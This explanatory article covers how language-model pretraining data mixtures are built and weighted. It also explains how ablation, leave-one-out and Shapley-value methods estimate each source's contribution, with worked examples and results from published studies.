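# Data mixtures and ablation-based estimates of source value in language model pretraining

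## How a pretraining corpus is assembled, mixed and scored

Most of what a large language model can do comes from the text its developers train it on. They gather that text from web pages, code repositories, books, scientific papers and reference works, and must decide how much of each to use. These shares are called the data mixture. To compare candidate mixtures, developers usually train similar models on different data and compare their scores. This comparison, called an ablation, helps them choose a mixture and is also the most direct evidence of what a single source contributes.

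Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. No labeling is needed, because the right answer is always the next token in the document. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) write in *The Common Pile v0.1* that a model gains its grasp of how language works and its general knowledge during this stage.

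### Sources, cleaning and stages

A source is a body of training text defined by where it came from. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, has 30 sources, including medical papers, questions and answers from StackExchange, patents, British parliamentary debates, American books from before 1929, wikis, source code, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The web makes up only a small part of it, since few web pages carry an open license. Most developers do not restrict themselves to openly licensed and public-domain text, and the web is by far their main source.

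Olmo 3 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple filters removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and text not in English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed duplicates in three steps. Removing exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted passages of 500 bytes or more, such as page headers and footers, that recurred across the corpus. These passages made up 14% of the remaining text. This left about 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number.

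Deduplication matters for mixing because a page that occurs a thousand times online would otherwise count a thousand times in training. After removing the copies, developers can choose which text to repeat. To prepare for this, the Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. Each of the 480 resulting groups could serve as a domain, the general term for any group of text that receives its own weight. The quality classifier learned to distinguish examples of chat, instructions and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles those examples. Choosing the examples therefore involves a judgment about which text is valuable, made before anyone compares mixtures.

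Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage, midtraining, on a smaller and more selective mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes its purpose as improving performance on targeted skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion in midtraining, and then on long documents. More than half of the midtraining text was synthetic. This text consisted of mathematics problems, programs, quiz questions and worked reasoning, largely generated by other models. Ettinger and colleagues kept such exercise-like data out of the main stage, partly because it has an outsized effect on test results and can confound ablations of other sources.

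Post-training, the last stage, turns the pretrained model into an assistant through example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. It uses little text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the amount at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

### Weights and repetition

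Formally, a mixture over *n* domains is a list of *n* weights, none negative, that sum to one. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, use this definition in their survey of the field. Multiplying a domain's weight by the token budget, the total number of tokens in the training run, gives the number of tokens drawn from that domain. Dividing the result by the domain's size gives the number of times the model reads it, in other words the number of epochs:

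$$\text{epochs}_i = \frac{\text{weight}_i \times \text{token budget}}{\text{size}_i}$$

If a source of 50 billion tokens has a weight of 20% in a run of one trillion tokens, the run needs 200 billion tokens from it, so the model trains on the whole source four times. A developer who will accept no more than four passes therefore cannot give this source a weight above 20% in that run.

Ettinger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 show how much the proportions of a real mixture can differ from those of the available text. The last column is the number of tokens used divided by the number available.

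| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of supply | Share of mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
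| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Code and mathematics gained most. Wikipedia, which developers have traditionally repeated because of its reputation, got less than one full pass. The averages also don't show a good deal of variation among the web pages. One scheme that the team gives as an illustration drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times.

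The simplest rule for setting weights is proportional sampling, in which each domain's weight equals its share of the available text. It keeps repetition as low as possible, and researchers often use it as a baseline, called the natural distribution. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight, which becomes impractical when domain sizes differ greatly. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens equally among the six sources in the table would assign 988 billion to each, and the model would have to train on Wikipedia and Wikibooks about 268 times.

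Temperature sampling covers the ground between the two. If *p* is a domain's proportional share and *T* is a number called the temperature, the new weight is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the weights match each domain's share of the text, and as *T* grows they approach equality. Suppose two domains hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the text and *T* is 2. Raising each share to the power of one half gives 0.949 and 0.316, and dividing each by their sum, 1.265, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1, and at the same budget, training samples the smaller domain 2.5 times as often as before.

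The method is most common in multilingual training, where English would otherwise dominate the data. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists temperatures from 1.43 for mBERT, an early multilingual model, to 3.33 for its successors XLM-R and mT5. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of Southeast Asian languages, used a much milder 1.21, which lowered English from 94.3% of the data to 89.7%.

Temperature sampling does not account for how often a small domain repeats. *UniMax* (2023) proposed giving every language an equal share of the budget, limiting the number of passes over each language's data, and dividing whatever is left among the larger languages. Newer methods include a similar limit in the search for a mixture. Kandpal and colleagues set their mixture by hand. They trained a separate model on each source that was large enough, adjusted the weights according to the results, and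 aimed for at most six repetitions in a run of one trillion tokens. An automatic method they tried did no better. When they later doubled the budget and kept the same mixture, some sources reached 16 passes, and they warn that a mixture made for the longer run would probably have scored higher.

For some years developers relied on a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on repeated text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026) have since refined it in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for one to sixteen epochs, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same result. A token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs with up to 20 training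 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also argues against a single limit, based on runs of 100 epochs on corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens.

Chai and Xiong also found that more predictable text loses value faster when repeated, so a single repetition cap for all sources is only a rough rule. When they trained models of different sizes on the same fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A small trial run can therefore make heavy repetition look harmless when it would hurt a larger model trained on the same text. All of these models are much smaller than Olmo 3, though, so the exact thresholds may not apply to it.

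### How developers score the result

The basic measure is validation loss. Developers keep some text out of training and measure how improbable each actual next token is under the model, averaged over the whole text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely options.

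Neither number allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently, since longer tokens are fewer but harder to predict. Bits per byte solves this by dividing the total loss, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes. If the tokens in the example average four bytes, the model scores 0.75 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong used the measure on held-out text from the same kind of source as the training data. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Olmo 3 mixture, used it on the correct answers to test questions, where a low score means the model gives the correct answer a high probability. A source can do well on one of these kinds of text and poorly on the other.

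Accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model gets right, is easier to interpret. But small models often do no better than chance at mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which leaves no differences in accuracy to compare. Bits per byte on the answers still differs between models at that scale, so Ettinger and colleagues used it for decisions about small models. They also dropped some benchmarks, including yes-or-no ones such as BoolQ, where models tended to swing between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other, and the changes in score were largely noise.

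The benchmark average, the mean score over a chosen set of tests, gives a developer one number to optimise. It can give some benchmarks more weight than others, even when nobody intends this. *Olmix* averages over 52 tasks and counts each subject of a large examination, and each programming language, as a separate task, so a benchmark with many parts has more influence than one with few. A capability that none of the tests measure has no influence. Kandpal and colleagues compared their corpus with others on tests that involved no programming, although a significant portion of their corpus was code. They noted that leaving the code out might have raised their scores.

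### Ablation and its cost

A data ablation compares training runs that differ only in their data. The architecture, number of parameters, token budget and training settings stay the same, so any difference in the scores probably comes from the data. Kandpal and colleagues used one to check whether the ready-made exercises in their corpus, such as question answering and summarisation, gave them an unfair advantage on the tests. They compared a model of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 28 billion tokens, with a similar model trained on every source except the exercises. The scores hardly changed, except for a notable drop on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The exercises therefore contributed little to the other scores, at least for a model of this size trained on all the other sources.

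Most developers could not run such an experiment at full size. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at 2.75 million dollars. The main pretraining phase alone comes to 44 days and almost 2 million dollars at the same rates. Removing each of the six sources in turn, with one complete run for comparison, would take seven such phases, or ten months and nearly 14 million dollars. Trying every combination of sources would take 63 phases. Even then, the experiment would test only whether to include or exclude each source, although its weight can take any value in between.

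Developers experiment on small models and apply the results to large ones. To choose the Olmo 3 mixture, the team trained models of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. Training computation is usually estimated as proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that estimate each of these runs used about a two-millionth of the computation of the 32-billion-parameter run. This saving makes systematic comparison possible, but the method assumes that small models rank mixtures in the same order as large ones.

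### Who publishes a mixture

A few developers fully disclose their pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues name Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus alongside Olmo as projects that release their data, and Kandpal and colleagues published the weight and repetition rate of every source. Other developers can also reuse open recipes. For example, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining on Olmo 3's published mixture, with changes to a few of the science and reasoning subsets.

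The large commercial laboratories mostly do not disclose their mixtures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure and found training data to be among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but averaged 30. Companies tend to do poorly on the index's five "data properties", which include the breakdown of the data by domain (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

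*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that California and the European Union both require developers to summarise what their training data contains. Compliance with the European rule is incomplete. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and could not find 20 others (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had all published some, often in places that took considerable effort to find. Even full compliance would not reveal the mixture weights, because the summaries report sizes only in broad bands, as Maynard, who compiles them into a dataset, notes. Public evidence on the value of sources comes mainly from open projects and academic experiments on small models, and outsiders have little means of checking whether commercial laboratories have found the same.

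## What it means for a source to have value

The value of a source is the change in a stated measure from including it, given the other sources, the token budget and the model. An ablation estimates this value as the difference between two scores. Several comparisons fit this definition and can give very different numbers for the same source, so what the difference means depends on what the developer compared.

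### Removal as replacement

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens: 60 billion from the web, 20 billion from books and 20 billion from research papers. To find out what the books contribute, the developer trains a second model without them. If the second run stops at 80 billion tokens, a lower score could come from removing the books or from training on a fifth fewer tokens. If the second run also uses 100 billion tokens, other text has to replace the books. Keeping web text and papers at their original three-to-one ratio means adding 15 billion tokens of web text and 5 billion of papers.

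The ablation then compares 20 billion tokens of books with 20 billion tokens of that particular substitute. A difference of zero would mean the model gained as much from the substitute as from the books, so the books could still be very useful. A negative difference would mean the substitute was better, but the books need not have done any harm.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long dealt with this problem in recipes and chemical formulations. The ingredients' shares must sum to one, so raising one share lowers the others, and no ingredient's effect can be measured separately from the rest.

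The choice of substitute can change whether a source's value is positive or negative. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested both on Chinese. Half of each model's text was Chinese, and nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese did much better, which the team attributes to the vocabulary that Japanese shares with Chinese. The Spanish text therefore has a negative value on this test when the substitute is Japanese, but it would have a positive value if the substitute were text that helps even less with Chinese.

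### Four measures and a worked example

Let *V*(*S*) be the score of a model trained on a set of sources *S*, and let *N* be the full set of *n* sources. The scores below are invented. Every run uses 100 billion tokens, and when a source is missing, the others replace its tokens in proportion to their shares.

| Sources in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 |
| Web | 40 |
| Books | 20 |
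| Papers | 22 |
| Web and books | 52 |
| Web and papers | 53 |
| Books and papers | 26 |
| All three | 54 |

The **leave-one-out** value is the loss from removing one source while keeping all the others:

$$\text{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The ablation-based estimate of value is 28 for the web (54 − 26), 1 for books (54 − 53) and 2 for papers (54 − 52).

The **gain from adding** a source to a base *S* is

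$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)$$

Adding books improves a model trained on the web alone by 12 points, one trained on papers by 4, and one trained on both by 1. Two teams that add the same books to different base mixtures can therefore report gains of 12 points and 1 point and both be correct. Leave-one-out measures the gain from adding a source to a base mixture that contains all the others.

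The **gain per token at the margin** concerns a small change in the shares. If *D* is the token budget, *w* the list of weights, and *V* is now a function of those weights, the gain from moving tokens from source *j* to source *i* is

$$m_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} - \frac{\partial V}{\partial w_j}\right)$$

The two derivatives are the rates at which the score rises with each weight. They cannot be calculated from the table, so suppose that moving one billion tokens from web to books lowers the score from 54 to 53.98. The marginal value of books is then −0.02 points per billion tokens, although their leave-one-out value is positive. The developer should use slightly fewer books but not drop them. Cao and colleagues derive that, at the best mixture in which every language has a positive share, an extra unit of share brings the same improvement whichever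 language receives it. Moving a few tokens between sources then gains nothing, so a marginal value of zero may simply mean that a developer has set the share well.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) estimates a related quantity by fitting one coefficient per domain to the scores of many small models, then shifting the coefficients so that they average zero. Each coefficient is the domain's value per unit of its share of the mixture, relative to the average domain. A constant coefficient implies that the last token of a domain is worth as much as the first, so the best mixture fills the top domains to their limits. With HellaSwag as the target, this rule filled four web topics. Assuming diminishing returns instead increased the number of topics in the mixture to eight.

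The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the **Shapley value** in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. For a data source, it is the average amount the score rises when that source is added, taken over every possible order of adding the sources one at a time.

| Order of adding | Web | Books | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, books, papers | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Web, papers, books | 40 | 1 | 13 |
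| Books, web, papers | 32 | 20 | 2 |
| Books, papers, web | 28 | 20 | 6 |
| Papers, web, books | 31 | 1 | 22 |
| Papers, books, web | 28 | 4 | 22 |
| **Average** | **33.2** | **9.7** | **11.2** |

Each row sums to 54, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The same result follows from a sum over subsets, weighted by how often each subset comes before source *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

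Here |*S*| is the number of sources in *S*.

### Redundancy and the choice of question

Dropping both books and papers lowers the score from 54 to 40, a loss of 14 points, even though their leave-one-out values of 1 and 2 add up to only 3. In this example, the model learns much the same things from books and papers, which score 20 and 22 separately but only 26 together. If only one is dropped, the other makes up for most of the loss. Leave-one-out values hold for one removal at a time, and adding them up is safe only if the sources don't overlap.

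The Shapley values do not predict the loss either. The values for books and papers sum to about 20.8, well above 14, because they also average over orders in which books or papers come before any web text.

Sources that complement each other produce the opposite pattern. If two sources are useless separately but worth 10 points together, removing either one loses all 10 points, so the leave-one-out values sum to 20, while the Shapley values are 5 each. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) state in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* that leave-one-out payments to data sellers are lower than Shapley payments when the sellers' data is similar, and higher when the buyer needs to combine their data. Real corpora probably contain both patterns, and Mao and Du found signs of both among the domains of the Pile, a public training corpus.

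A developer deciding whether to drop the books needs to know how the model would change without them. With web text and papers still in the mixture, the difference is 1 point, and the figure of 9.7 is irrelevant. For a developer who has only web text and is considering buying the books, the relevant figure is the gain of 12 points.

A court or a market dividing credit among the owners has a different problem. Leave-one-out would assign 31 of the 54 points and leave 23 unassigned. The owners of the books and the owners of the papers would each receive almost nothing, because the other source would still be in the mixture, although the developer would lose 14 points without both. Shapley values divide all 54 points, but they depend partly on models that nobody would build, such as one trained only on papers. The right division depends on what it is for, so it can't be determined from the scores.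 The same difficulty affects the copyright dispute over what one book is worth.

### What value depends on

The other data affects a source's value even when no single source duplicates it. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied a fixed source as more and more sources join it from a common population. They proved that with many sources its Shapley value approaches

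$$\phi_i \approx \frac{s_i}{\bar{s}} \; c_i \; \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}}{n}$$

where *s* is the source's size, *s̄* the average size of the others, and *c* a measure of how its content differs from theirs in ways that affect the score. The last factor is 0.283 for 10 sources and 0.052 for 100. By this approximation a source loses more than four fifths of its value as the collection grows from 10 to 100 sources, although its own text stays the same. The proof assumes that the score depends smoothly on the composition of the pooled data and not on its amount. That roughly suits a fixed token budget, so long as no source is so small that the model must repeat it many times.

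Repetition is one reason the budget matters. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of carefully edited Wikipedia articles with a much larger web corpus and measured loss on held-out articles of the same kind. As the budget grew, the best share for the articles fell, because a constant share of a longer run means more passes over the same text. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the best share at about a sixteenth of the full budget was 85 percentage points higher than at the full budget. For a model of 30 million parameters, the gap was 25 points. A short run would therefore have overestimated the best share for the full budget, especially for the larger model.

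A source's value does not always change so much with model size. Cao and colleagues estimated how much text in each of six languages helped a model with each of the others, using models of 50 million and 243 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.989, excluding each language's effect on itself. All six corpora were large enough to avoid repetition at that budget, which may explain part of the agreement, and the range of model sizes was narrow.

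A source's value also depends on the stage of training. The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes static mixing, which keeps one mixture throughout, from dynamic mixing, which changes it as the model's needs change. For example, mmBERT, a multilingual model, was trained with a sampling temperature that rose from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33, giving smaller languages a larger share in later phases. If a source is more useful late in training than early, removing it from the entire run gives a single figure for both periods. Removing it only from midtraining measures its effect during that stage.

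Finally, a source's value depends on the measure. Baniecki and colleagues' four topics for HellaSwag were health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content, a plausible list for a test of everyday common sense. When they aimed for low loss on the Common Pile, a version of the method that allowed for diminishing returns selected pages about hardware from the same corpus, a topic that was not chosen for HellaSwag even when they selected eight topics.

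### The case for Shapley values

Researchers had already used the Shapley value in machine learning to measure the importance of a model's input features. In 2019 two papers pioneered its use for valuing training data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were working with a large American hospital on a market in which analysts would pay to train models on patients' records, and needed a rule for dividing the payments. They argued for the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

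- The values of all contributors sum to the value of the whole dataset.
- Two contributors who would improve every possible set of other data equally receive the same value, and one who never improves any set receives nothing.
- If two scores are added together, each contributor's values for them add up too.

The other paper, *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), gives similar conditions but leaves out the first. Leave-one-out meets all the remaining conditions as stated, contrary to the paper's claim. It fails the requirement that the values sum to the total, as the missing 23 points in the example show. The argument for Shapley over leave-one-out therefore rests mostly on that requirement, which matters a good deal for dividing a payment but very little for deciding what to train on.

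To test Shapley values in practice, Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected the examples from the lowest value upward. Inspecting in order of Shapley value found the errors with the fewest inspections, while using leave-one-out values did little better than random inspection on two of the three datasets. They also treated 22 British health centres as sources for a model that predicts cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, possibly because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not separate its patients with the disease from those without it. These experiments used small prediction models, not pretrained language models. Ghorbani and Zou add that data without value in one context could be very valuable in another, and they do not propose paying people exactly what the formula gives.

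### Objections and cost

The conditions constrain how to divide a score once *V* is known for every subset, but someone must first define *V*. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that reasonable definitions can lead to very different values, and that someone with an interest in the result can search for a favourable definition. One such choice is how to score very small datasets. An analyst may decide to treat a model trained on too little data as no better than an untrained one, and one public software package ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default.

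The same choice arises in the worked example. If the developer treats any model trained on a single source as unusable and scores it 0, the Shapley value of the web falls from 33.2 to 26.8 and that of books rises from 9.7 to 13.3. The model trained on all three sources and the leave-one-out values do not change.

Owners can also influence the result by changing what counts as one source. In what *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls a shell company attack, a provider splits its data among several nominal owners and collects more in total. Suppose the owner of the books registers them as two collections, and a model learns as much from either one as from both. The combined Shapley value of the books rises from 9.7 to 12.8, while that of papers falls from 11.2 to 8.9. Lee and colleagues propose a version of the Shapley value that resists such splitting. Under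 leave-one-out, each collection would have a value of zero, since the other would replace it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) also considers owners who duplicate or paraphrase their text, and notes that existing methods assume the units of data are fixed in advance.

The most serious objection for a developer comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. They describe two cases with three data owners. In the first, each owner's data covers a different third of the test. In the second, two owners hold identical data covering two thirds of the test, and the third owner covers the rest. Every owner has a Shapley value of one third in both cases, yet dropping the first owner's data lowers the score by a third in the first case and not at all in the second. Wang and colleagues prove that, without some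 assumption about how scores behave, comparing two datasets by Shapley values alone is no more reliable than guessing. They extend the result to leave-one-out values. Shapley values do select well when the data divides into good and bad examples and replacing a bad one with a good one never lowers the score. These conditions may fit mislabeled images better than books and research papers.

Fan and colleagues identify a further problem in markets where sellers know their own costs of supplying data and report them to a buyer. Under both leave-one-out and Shapley payments, a seller can profit by misreporting these costs. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues recommend an established auction rule that makes honest reporting each seller's best strategy while minimizing what the buyer pays.

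Exact Shapley values also require too many training runs to be practical for most corpora. With *n* sources there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 non-empty subsets, and each requires a trained model. Cao and colleagues would have needed 1,023 pretraining runs for the 10 languages in their study, so they used an approximation based on a single run. The 17 domains that Mao and Du analysed would need 131,071. Both 2019 papers reduce the work by sampling random orders, and Ghorbani and Zou also stop partway through an order once the score is close to that of the full dataset. Under a fixed budget, however, adding a source changes the shares of all the others, so each sampled subset still requires a new run from the beginning. Leave-one-out needs only *n* + 1 runs, or 18 for the 17 domains.

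## Experiments that remove, add or replace one source

Most published evidence on the value of sources comes from experiments that change one part of the training data and keep the rest the same. The results of these experiments depend on several design choices, and careful teams have reached different conclusions about the same source.

### Designing the comparison

An experimenter first fixes a baseline corpus and a way of training on it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's account of building a 3-billion-parameter model called SmolLM3, gives a typical baseline for testing changes to a model's design. The baseline model has one billion parameters and trains on 45 billion tokens, of which 70% are from educational web pages, 20% are Python code and 10% are mathematics. A run took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors. The team ran its main tests of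 data on the full 3-billion-parameter model, with 50 or 100 billion tokens, because a very small model may learn poorly from a mixture of languages that a larger one can handle.

The experimenter then makes a single change. If a team adds a source and also tightens a filter, it can't tell which change improved the score. Hugging Face advises testing changes separately, combining those that work, and testing the combination.

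Under a fixed token budget, removing or adding a source also changes the amount of other data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore used two settings. In the "competitive" setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In the "additive" setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. Any harm from code in the additive setting can't be due to a reduction in English, but the training runs are longer. To separate the effect of code from that of longer training, the team also trained English-only models at each of the longer budgets. They point out that an earlier comparison was between a model trained on about 42 billion tokens, including code, and one trained on about 26.5 billion tokens without code.

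The training settings have to match, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, needs particular care. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, and scores tend to rise noticeably as it falls. A model that has completed this phase will therefore look better than one stopped halfway, even if both were trained on identical data.

Two runs on the same data end with slightly different scores because the initial parameters are random. Experimenters can measure this variation by repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Petty and colleagues trained five models for every mixture in each setting, which took roughly 750 days of computing time on one of Google's TPU processors. Few teams repeat runs for larger models.

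Hugging Face warns that a model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the text is easier to predict, not because the model is more capable. The team therefore scored its trial models on benchmarks. It mostly checked which answer the model gave the highest probability, without listing the options in the prompt, because models early in training do badly with lettered choices. To save time, it used 1,000 questions from each of the larger benchmarks, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

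Before testing any data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly, with some adjustments by hand. They could then evaluate a candidate source of code on a whole group of programming benchmarks instead of one. To estimate the noise, they scored the last 50 saved copies of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model. These copies are nearly identical, so a benchmark on which their scores vary widely cannot detect a small effect of data. One programming benchmark, CruxEval, was so noisy that they removed it from the average and tracked it separately.

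### The Pretrainer's Guide

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early study of this kind. The team trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of two public corpora, C4 (a filtered 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl) and the Pile, whose 22 sources they grouped into nine domains. They trained one model on the whole Pile and nine others on the Pile, each with a different domain removed. They then fine-tuned every model, training it further on examples of question answering, and tested it on 27 other sets of questions.

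| Domain removed | Share of the corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8% |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.4% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 14.9% | −1.2% |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1% |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% |

Removing Common Crawl lowered the average score the most, but books had the largest effect relative to their size. For each percentage point of the corpus removed, the average fell by 0.39% for books and 0.18% for Common Crawl. Removing the domain closest to a test did not always lower scores on that test the most. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover enough academic material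 to make up for the missing papers. PubMed seems to have had no such substitute, since removing it lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than removing any other domain did.

The lower half of the table is much less certain than the top. The team had the resources for only one run per corpus, and some of the detailed results look like noise. Social text made up 1.2% of the Pile, yet removing it moved the scores for four of the seven groups of questions by about 3.5%, two up and two down. All nine removals lowered the scores on web and common-sense questions, as one would expect if the single baseline model happened to do well on them. Petty and colleagues also object that the study did not control for the volume of data, so the effect of a removal may partly come from having less text. The same objection applies to the study's advice to include as many sources as possible.

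Longpre and colleagues also studied the age of text by training four models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the models on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same period as the test. The drop was steeper when the test was newer than the training text, but models trained on newer text also did worse on old tests. In a model with 20 million parameters, the average drop was only 0.08 points and barely correlated with the gap in years, so the effect would not have been visible in an experiment on small models alone.

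### Quality and toxicity filters

A filter removes text by a property rather than by origin, but the comparison works the same way. The Pretrainer's Guide used the quality filter from Google's PaLM model. This filter favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Dropping the worst-scoring 9% of C4 raised the average question-answering score by 2.5%, and keeping only 46% of the text still raised it by 0.7% over the baseline. Scores on questions about books fell at every threshold, by 2.2% to 6.7%, even though books were among the filter's examples of good writing.

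Toxicity filters had a different effect. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that rates text for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Removing the 39% of C4 with the highest ratings lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced toxic language least often but were the worst at recognising it, a skill used in content moderation. Removing the *least* toxic 8% instead led to better recognition than any other toxicity filter and improved question answering by 1.7%.

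Removing domains from the Pile produced the same trade-off. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%, while removing Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%. Longpre and colleagues recommend favouring recognition during pretraining and curbing toxic output later, for example by training the model to follow instructions. The value of this advice depends on how well the later training works, which they did not test.

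Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, offer an explanation for the loss of accuracy. The NVIDIA team classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Pages on "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest proportion of high-quality text of any domain, and most of them were news articles on topics such as war and protests. A toxicity filter is likely to remove some of this reporting along with abusive text.

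### How much code to include

Developers add code to training data so that models can program, but many also believed that it improved reasoning in general. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* with 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. The study, first released in August 2024, became the standard reference for the claim.

In the simplest experiment, six models of 470 million parameters were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the text. With 25% code, the average score on reasoning in ordinary language was 3.4% higher than without code. The benefit lasted up to about 75% code, but a model trained on code alone scored 18.3% lower. Scores on factual knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%, while programming scores rose steadily.

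The study is better known for larger gains of 8.2% in reasoning and about 4% in factual knowledge, which come from a different comparison. One model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone. The other trained first on equal parts of code and text, then on 200 billion tokens of text with 10% code. The second recipe changed both the amount of code and when the model received it. A model trained on half code throughout improved on the text-only model by only 3.2% in reasoning, which suggests that the order produced much of the 8.2% gain.

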